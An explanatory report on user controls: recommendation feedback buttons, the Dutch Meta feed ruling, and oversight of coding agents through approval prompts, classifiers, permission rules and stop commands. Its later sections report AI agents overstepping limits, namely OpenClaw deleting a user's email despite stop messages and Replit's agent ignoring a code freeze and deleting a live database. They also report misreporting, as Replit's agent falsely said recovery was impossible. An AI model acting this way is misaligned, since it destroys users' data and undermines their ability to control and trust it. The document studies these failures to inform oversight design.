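TikTok's main feed, the For You page, depends heavily on what people watch, so even skipping a video affects it. To isolate the effect of a button, researchers need accounts that have watched and skipped exactly the same videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to create such accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

Researchers recorded the data that the TikTok app sends to the company as an account watches or skips videos. They then altered the data to look as if it came from a new account and sent it again. In a trial, four cloned accounts got about as many cooking videos as the original account, and many more than accounts with no history.

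The researchers ran the main experiment fifteen times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases, and each phase lasted for 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the For You page, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. In this phase, 44.5% of the videos in the cooking feed were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5%, from a much lower baseline of 1.5%.
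2. Four clones of that account then signalled that they had lost interest. Two skipped every video on the topic. The other two watched each one and then pressed "Not interested".
3. One account from each pair went back to watching videos on the topic, while the other carried on as before.

Before starting the second phase for all three topics, Kaplan and colleagues did a simpler test with cooking that also included two clones that never stopped watching. Each pair of accounts saw 400 videos in total:

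| What the accounts did | Cooking videos | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The wanted outcome is a video that isn't about cooking. Compared with watching, pressing the button raises the probability of this outcome by ΔP = 0.9525 − 0.695 = 0.2575, or almost 26 percentage points. Compared with skipping, pressing the button raises it by 0.9525 − 0.84 = 0.1125, or about 11 points.

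The larger figure better measures the button's own effect, assuming that these accounts also watched each cooking video before pressing it, as they did in the main experiment. The smaller one is closer to what a real person would gain, because someone tired of cooking videos will probably skip them anyway. It may still be too low, because TikTok normally treats watching a video as a sign of interest, and a person who pressed the button straight away might get a better result. As it was, the accounts that pressed the button had no significantly greater share of cooking videos than accounts whose feeds TikTok had not personalised.

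In ten of the fifteen full runs, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

### What happened when accounts started watching again

The third phase tested how long these effects lasted. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching videos on the topic got significantly more of them than its twin, which was still skipping them or pressing the button.

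| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button's effect therefore lasted longer than the effect of skipping, but a change in behaviour sometimes undid it. Whether this is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want the feed to adapt, but someone trying to stop gambling who watches a few betting videos in a weak moment would be much better off if TikTok kept applying the earlier request. The system records the same behaviour in both cases, and "Not interested" doesn't let people specify how long the request should last.

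Kaplan and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real users. Their accounts focused on one topic and rejected it more persistently than most people would. The accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, and they didn't develop new interests that might have pushed the old one out of the feed. The researchers also don't dismiss users who say the button does nothing, since an effect can be statistically significant and still be smaller than people expect.

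Results from TikTok may also become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that watching a video now influenced the feed more than following its creator, the reverse of the original result. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website, but actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Some of TikTok's controls may therefore work on a phone but not in a browser. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by running the mobile app on simulated phones.

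### How both audits can be right

The YouTube and TikTok audits took place years apart, and the differences in platform and date may explain some of the gap between their results. But Liu and colleagues studied YouTube within months of Mozilla's experiment and got a result much closer to TikTok's. This suggests that the number of clicks matters more than the platform. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over nearly seven months and otherwise watched whatever they liked, possibly including videos similar to those they had rejected. The simulated users rejected one unwanted video after another and did little else.

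The studies also measured different things. Mozilla measured how often later recommendations, on the homepage and beside other videos, resembled one rejected video. Kaplan and colleagues measured what share of a single feed an entire topic took up while the accounts were still pressing the button. A few clicks could easily have little effect on Mozilla's measure while dozens of clicks had a large effect on Kaplan and colleagues' measure.

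None of these researchers varied the number of clicks, so their work doesn't establish whether a person needs five or fifty. This matters because whether the button is cosmetic depends on how people use it. On this evidence, "Not interested" gave real control over YouTube's homepage to a very persistent user, but not much to someone who clicked it now and then.

### Finding the button

Many people never use the "Not interested" button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and estimated that 44% of such users didn't know the button existed. Only about 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. This suggests that the main obstacle is finding the button.

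On YouTube, the button is in a menu behind three dots. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues had to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger down on the video to reach the button. "Share" is an odd place for a button meant for rejecting videos.

Results from Mozilla's extension suggest how much a better position might help. Volunteers who saw its one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those with only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant because people varied so much, but it became significant when Mozilla excluded the heaviest users (50 compared with 23). The extra button didn't noticeably reduce how much people watched, so YouTube couldn't easily object that it would drive viewers away.

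Users may not be able to tell from experience which control to use. In Liu and colleagues' survey, users rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.10 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" 3.42, although "Not interested" had removed more of each topic in the experiment. This may be because it's much easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become less common.

### A choice that reset itself

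Some of Mozilla's volunteers complained that unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then returned. In the online summary, one person removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their watch history in December 2021. Similar medical horror stories, including one about a man who drank a snow globe, kept appearing for three months, and the grandmother video itself reappeared within about two months. On average, though, Mozilla found that the controls did not become less effective over time. The videos may have seemed to return mainly because the controls had blocked so few of them in the first place.

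Facebook and Instagram clearly failed to preserve users' choice of feed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what they will like. Meta offered such a feed, but its apps switched back to the profiled one whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this in September 2025.

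On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the law. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users must act deliberately to choose the feed without profiling, and it did not accept that merely moving around the app was a deliberate decision to reverse that choice. It also held that making people choose again every time they open the app leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

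The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta had to preserve a user's choice of feed when they changed sections or reopened the app. It also had to make the option "directly and easily accessible" on Facebook's homepage, on Instagram's Android homepage and in the Reels video sections of both services. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it failed to comply.

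The case was urgent because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the changes came too late for the election. Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because of technical problems.

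Meta appealed, but shortly before the hearing it dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law. It argued mainly that the case was no longer urgent. On 10 March 2026, the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the old limit gave a company of Meta's size too little reason to comply. (At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached it in 50 days.)

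Meta still denies the violation and told the court it would contest it in full proceedings. According to Fabbri, it has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In the meantime, the orders apply only in the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom explains in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it spent months using Meta's apps to check whether the company was obeying the orders.

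Even a lasting choice can have drawbacks. When the first ruling came out, Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that people who chose the other feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The appeal court didn't consider this complaint because the group hadn't attached a legal claim to it. The court rejected another complaint, that Instagram's small downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach the other feed on iPhones, reasoning that the symbol commonly indicates a menu.

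Fabbri asks whether people will use the extra control once they have it. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was trying to find out too. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

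## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent stops and waits for an answer when it shows a permission prompt, so users can't overlook the prompt the way many YouTube users have overlooked the "Not interested" button. If they refuse permission, the command doesn't run. Yet when Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested such prompts on 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

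A coding agent is an AI system that programs from instructions in ordinary language. To fix a bug, it reads the project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It does much of this through shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. A shell command can list the files in a folder, but it can also delete them or upload them to a public website, so coding agents often ask for permission before running one.

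### A gate that holds

According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Other products work similarly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tests five harnesses, the programs that connect an AI model to a computer's files and tools, and finds that four of them wait for an answer without any time limit. This makes the prompt a true approval gate, because the command waits even when the programmer is away.

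Refusing a permission request blocks a command but not the purpose behind it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed another 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, it stopped asking and kept working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. Salerno and colleagues suggest that people need separate ways to say "don't read my password file" and "don't try anything that needs my password".

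Approval prompts often give users little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but others typically can't. Even programmers can struggle to judge a command like "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in a file that the prompt doesn't show.

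*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files; some reports involved both. The agent may also write the description shown with its command, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation.

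### One dangerous command per session

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar approval requests. It can lead people to approve even a readable prompt without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) used the term in March, when users were approving 93% of prompts. Anthropic reported a direct test of approval fatigue in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

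Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The altered prompt was a seeded error, a known and harmless fault that researchers plant to measure whether the person in charge catches it.

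The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
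| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

All these commands would have run with neither safeguard, so a safeguard's effect, ΔP, is the share it blocks. ΔP was 0.136 for the testers alone and 0.890 for the classifier alone. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 (137 + 800 + 6), for a ΔP of 0.896. Adding a human to the classifier raises the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points, or about one more in every 176 dangerous commands, while adding the classifier to the human raises it by 76 points.

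The testers contributed less than one would expect from their 13.6% catch rate. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (0.136 × 116), but they caught only six. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked more innocent to people, in which case a human reviewer is a poor backup where a backup matters most.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, blocking about 17% of those that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been faster clickers than the rest.

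But even early in a session, about 83% of the dangerous commands got through. Fatigue during the session raised that rate, but it can't be the main cause. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have cared much about the code.

### What a 97% approval rate means

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many click without reading. The seeded errors support that view, but the approval rate alone doesn't.

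If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random, without reading any, also approves 97% but stops only about one harmful request. If only five requests were harmful, a 97% approval rate would mean the reviewer refused at least 25 good ones. The approval rate is uninformative until someone knows how many requests deserved refusal, and planting a bad request is one way to find out.

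Users are much more likely to say no when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This suggests that people pay attention when they have something worth reading. But a rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain a mistake, because an otherwise satisfied Claude Code user who wants to change a detail would also choose "No, keep planning".

The settings people use to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. Many users were therefore still prompted for minor commands but not for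 the ones that could do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

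Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve prompts because they are tired or facing a deadline, so software that learns from past decisions could turn a bad habit into a permanent permission if it treats those approvals as a lasting preference.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic gains from fewer prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also an Anthropic publication, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among business customers, people who use the classifier also submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic both commissioned the test and built the classifier that performed best in it, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

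The code wasn't the testers' own and a bad approval couldn't hurt them, so real programmers may take more care. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more closely when a request would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Real stakes would have to raise the catch rate more than sixfold to match the classifier's.

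The classifier's 89% probably overstates its accuracy too, because clearly dangerous commands are the easy cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

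Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from the classifier to manual approval when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is riskier. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

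### Checking finished work

A fairer test of human review might give people a finished piece of work and time to examine it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 36 programmers, each using a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it in.

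They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Of the 43 failures with valid ratings, they had handed in 34 (79%) with a confidence of four or five out of five.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked the work. Behavioural oversight consists of the visible things they did, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight means that they found and fixed the defect. The distinction shows where the checking failed:

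| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.)

Nearly all participants checked the agent's code in some way, but many of their checks could not have found the problem. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. One participant assumed the code was correct once the tests and automatic checks had passed, which resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow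 an automated output instead of checking it against other information.

Participants' confidence predicted success poorly, but their ratings of their own thoroughness predicted it somewhat better. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed another generally felt they had been more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent longer on the defects they resolved, about 11 minutes on average compared with six on those they didn't.

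After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Caution may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this pattern could easily change in a larger study.

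The tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is not a general catch rate for finished code. It also isn't directly comparable with the 13.6%, because looking for a subtle bug is different from looking for a dangerous command. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that replacing many small approvals with one large review will solve the problem, since people can check a lot, feel sure of the result and still miss the flaw that matters.

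### Plans and standing rules

Another option is to ask the user to make the main decision before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. When the plan is ready, the user can let the agent proceed with automated review, choose to approve each edit separately, or send the agent back to planning. The user reads one clear proposal instead of dozens of cryptic requests, which may be why people push back more often.

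A sensible plan can include a step that goes wrong. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a project). The agent tried to delete those on the shared server, but the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. Many people would have approved a plan with the same wording.

Rules set in advance can be more precise. In Claude Code, a user can allow a type of action, require a prompt for it or deny it, and a deny rule applies in every mode. An instruction typed in the conversation is a weaker limit, though it's easy to mistake for such a rule. If the user types "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload code. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

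Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background would benefit from writing their own rules. The 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

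| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model, then user for referred actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user for "ask" actions | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Even for private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking anything useful. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

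It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Perhaps they felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment, and only its difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the supposed overreach may have been welcome. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a good assistant might do.

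Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for advance rules in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern comes too late to prevent some harms. They imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense alone, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, a pattern that no prompt about a single meeting would reveal.

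They propose that the person write down the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and when it must ask. The person then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. In the secretary's case, the head of the group would notice the pattern and give supervision a higher priority.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements can become a ritual. An organisation can produce well-written rules and regular inspection records without changing anything the agent does. They argue that the requirements make this easier to recognise, but admit that nothing in the approach prevents it. Inspection also takes attention, so more records won't help people who lack the time or energy to read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records of what their agents do, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the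 agent's reasoning because they lack time or energy, or because there is too much of it.

### Handing the gate to a classifier

The classifier in Anthropic's study is part of auto mode, introduced in March 2026. The agent can mostly read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Other actions generally go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

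When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. The user can also approve a blocked action.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and it is now the default for new interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Actions that the classifier allows no longer need a person's approval, though a person can still stop them. The usefulness of that control depends on how reliably someone can halt an agent that is already acting.

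### Less control or less pretence?

There is a strong case that users have lost very little. A typical tester stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and would have added almost no protection beyond the classifier's. Many users had already turned the prompts off. The old prompts also made people responsible for commands they had barely read, which is the danger Gaube and colleagues see in badly designed oversight. Anyone who still wants the prompts can restore them with a keyboard shortcut.

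But the testers' average performance doesn't describe every user. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable if careful reviewers do much better than the testers did, but the study didn't measure whether they do.

The study also compared the classifier with existing prompts, and improved prompts might have done better. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 18 requests in plain language refused about 60% of the overreaching ones. But they had no other task and were judging everyday actions, so a busy programmer can't be expected to do as well. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten didn't improve their judgement. Still, a fairer test would compare the classifier with prompts that begin with a warning and show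 which files would change and whether the change can be undone.

The classifier also checks for less than the person it replaces. It mainly checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, while a person can refuse a command because it's a bad idea. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. Both mainly wanted a say in what the agent did in their name, rather than protection against a disaster.

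The old approval prompts offered little real protection against dangerous commands, and most users are probably safer with the new default. However, it does reduce users' ability to steer the work, at least for those who were reading the prompts. They can regain much of that ability by reviewing plans, writing firm rules and switching to manual approval for sensitive work, but only if they know that the default has changed what happens when they do nothing.

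## Stop commands to agents that are already acting

A user who no longer approves each action has to rely on being able to stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, sent three increasingly urgent messages from her phone telling an AI agent to stop deleting her email. It continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that lets an AI model use a person's accounts and files and takes instructions through chat apps. It already had a stop command that she could have sent from the same chat.

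### Asking the model or cutting it off

A message-based stop adds words to the conversation and works only if the model reads and follows them. An independent stop works without the model's cooperation, by ending the agent's process (the running program), withdrawing the credentials it uses to access an account, or cutting its network connection.

Independent stops have limits too. A mail server may still carry out requests it accepted before the process ended. Withdrawing the credentials blocks later requests, even from a second copy of the agent. Cutting the network protects the email account but not the files on the agent's own computer.

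*What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. (The same is not true of shutting down AI across a country or an industry.) But a user whose agent runs on a company's servers has no cable to unplug and needs the company to provide an independent stop.

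A message-based stop can fail even if the model would obey it. One reason is that the model may not see the message right away. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* says that, under the default setting in mid-2026, OpenClaw carries out every action in the batch the model has requested before adding new messages to the conversation. If one of those actions is a command that works through thousands of emails, the model won't see "stop" until the command finishes. Two other settings, described in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, hold ordinary messages until the run is over.

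An agent can also lose earlier instructions when its software condenses a long conversation, as can happen in Claude Code. OpenClaw does this, in a step called compaction, when the conversation and everything else the agent has read fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail. If an instruction such as "ask me first" is lost, the model may act without asking.

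Some actions cannot be undone. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages through his iMessage account. Stopping the agent would have prevented further messages, but it would not have recalled those already sent.

### Four messages to OpenClaw

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. Yue had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Nuclear option". It trashed or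 archived hundreds of emails.

The approval gate and phone stop control Yue thought she had were only sentences in her conversation with the agent, given how she had set them up and used them.

She blamed compaction for the failure of the gate, saying that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction and "it lost my original instruction". This is plausible, but it may not be the full explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if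 the rule was missing from its context window when the deletions began.

The cause of the second failure is clearer. OpenClaw checks incoming messages for certain stop words and, if it finds one, ends the run without consulting the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the old list had six words ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt") plus the command "/stop". The message had to contain the stop word and nothing else, so "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match, and even "Stop!" would apparently have failed because of the exclamation mark. OpenClaw therefore treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation, though the single word "stop" would probably have worked.

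It isn't clear whether the model read Yue's messages and carried on, or whether they were still waiting in the queue. She ended the deletions by killing all the processes on her Mac mini, an independent stop that she couldn't reach from her phone.

OpenClaw's developers then added more than a dozen phrases to the list, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. The first version of the change included a test that "do not do that" would not stop the agent. By the time OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, that phrase did stop it, as did stop words in several other languages. The code change doesn't mention Yue, but its wording and date strongly suggest that it was a response to her experience.

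The message must still match a listed phrase exactly, so "please stop deleting my email" would go to the model. Exact matching prevents the program from halting at "don't stop until you've finished", as it would if it reacted to the word "stop" anywhere. But users have to know which phrases work, and these can change. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "halt" but no longer "wait".

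The same page gives a separate command for ending background processes the agent has left running. It tells users to ask the agent to run the command, so stopping these processes this way depends on the model carrying out the request.

The agent also wrote Yue's rule into its memory file, which survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it.

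### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

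Lemkin's freeze was a series of chat messages. Nothing in Replit's system blocked changes while the freeze was in force, and SaaStr says enforcing a real one was "simply impossible" there. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so an agent working on a test version could destroy the real records.

A faster stop button would have been little help, because destructive database commands can remove everything almost at once. Only undo helped. The agent said that recovery was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted, in words reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". (Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data manually, so it isn't clear how much of the process was automatic.)

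SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so it may have produced a plausible but false answer. Either way, Lemkin had a working undo and nearly lost the use of it because he asked the agent about it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and announced that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones. Replit also improved its restore system, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning mode that makes no changes.

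Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores every instruction. The planning mode lets people discuss their project safely, but SaaStr points out that it doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent resumes work.

Replit now offers both kinds of stop. By default, its agent handles queued messages after it finishes its current turn, but a user can move a message into the current turn. A separate "Stop" button interrupts the work.

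### How much is lost before the stop works

Even a reliable stop takes time to use. If an agent does damage at a steady rate, then:

loss = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes two emails per second. Its user takes 40 seconds to notice, then 10 seconds to decide to stop it and send the command. The command takes another 10 seconds to work. The agent deletes 2 × (40 + 10 + 10) = 120 emails before it stops.

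Changes to the design affect this number very differently:

| Change to the design | Calculation | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 60 | 120 |
| The stop works instantly | 2 × 50 | 100 |
| The stop message waits two minutes for a command to finish | 2 × 170 | 340 |
| The agent can delete only one email every five seconds | 0.2 × 60 | 12 |
| Each deletion waits 45 seconds, and the stop cancels those still waiting | 2 × (60 − 45) | 30 |
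| The agent must ask again after every 25 deletions | 25 | 25 |
| Undo restores 95% of the deleted emails | 0.05 × 120 | 6 |

A perfect stop button saves only 20 of the 120 emails, because the person causes most of the delay. Holding each deletion for at least a minute would save them all, and few people need an email deleted sooner than that. But this works only if the stop also cancels the waiting deletions. OpenClaw's session-wide abort cancels queued requests before it ends the active run, so that the next request can't start while the session is still stopping.

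The effect of the stop, ΔP, also depends on how much there is to lose. The agent would need 50 minutes to empty an inbox of 6,000 emails, so a stop that works after one minute saves 98% of them. An inbox of 100 emails would be empty after 50 seconds, so the same stop would save none.

If the user is away for an hour, however, the agent could delete 7,200 emails from a large enough inbox. A 45-second delay would save only the last 90. Undo would still restore 95%, leaving 360 lost. The batch limit would do best, losing only 25 emails, as long as the user didn't return and approve the next batch without looking. The experience with approval prompts suggests that this is a real risk.

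Undo is a form of control because users usually care more about having their emails tomorrow than about whether the emails disappeared for an hour. With undo, they don't have to react within seconds. However, the backup has to last until somebody discovers the damage, and it has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete emails may also be able to empty the trash. Restoring can also discard good work. In a post quoted by The Stack, Masad described Replit's feature as a "one-click restore for your entire project state", which would normally remove everything done since that earlier state.

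### Emergency stops on industrial machines

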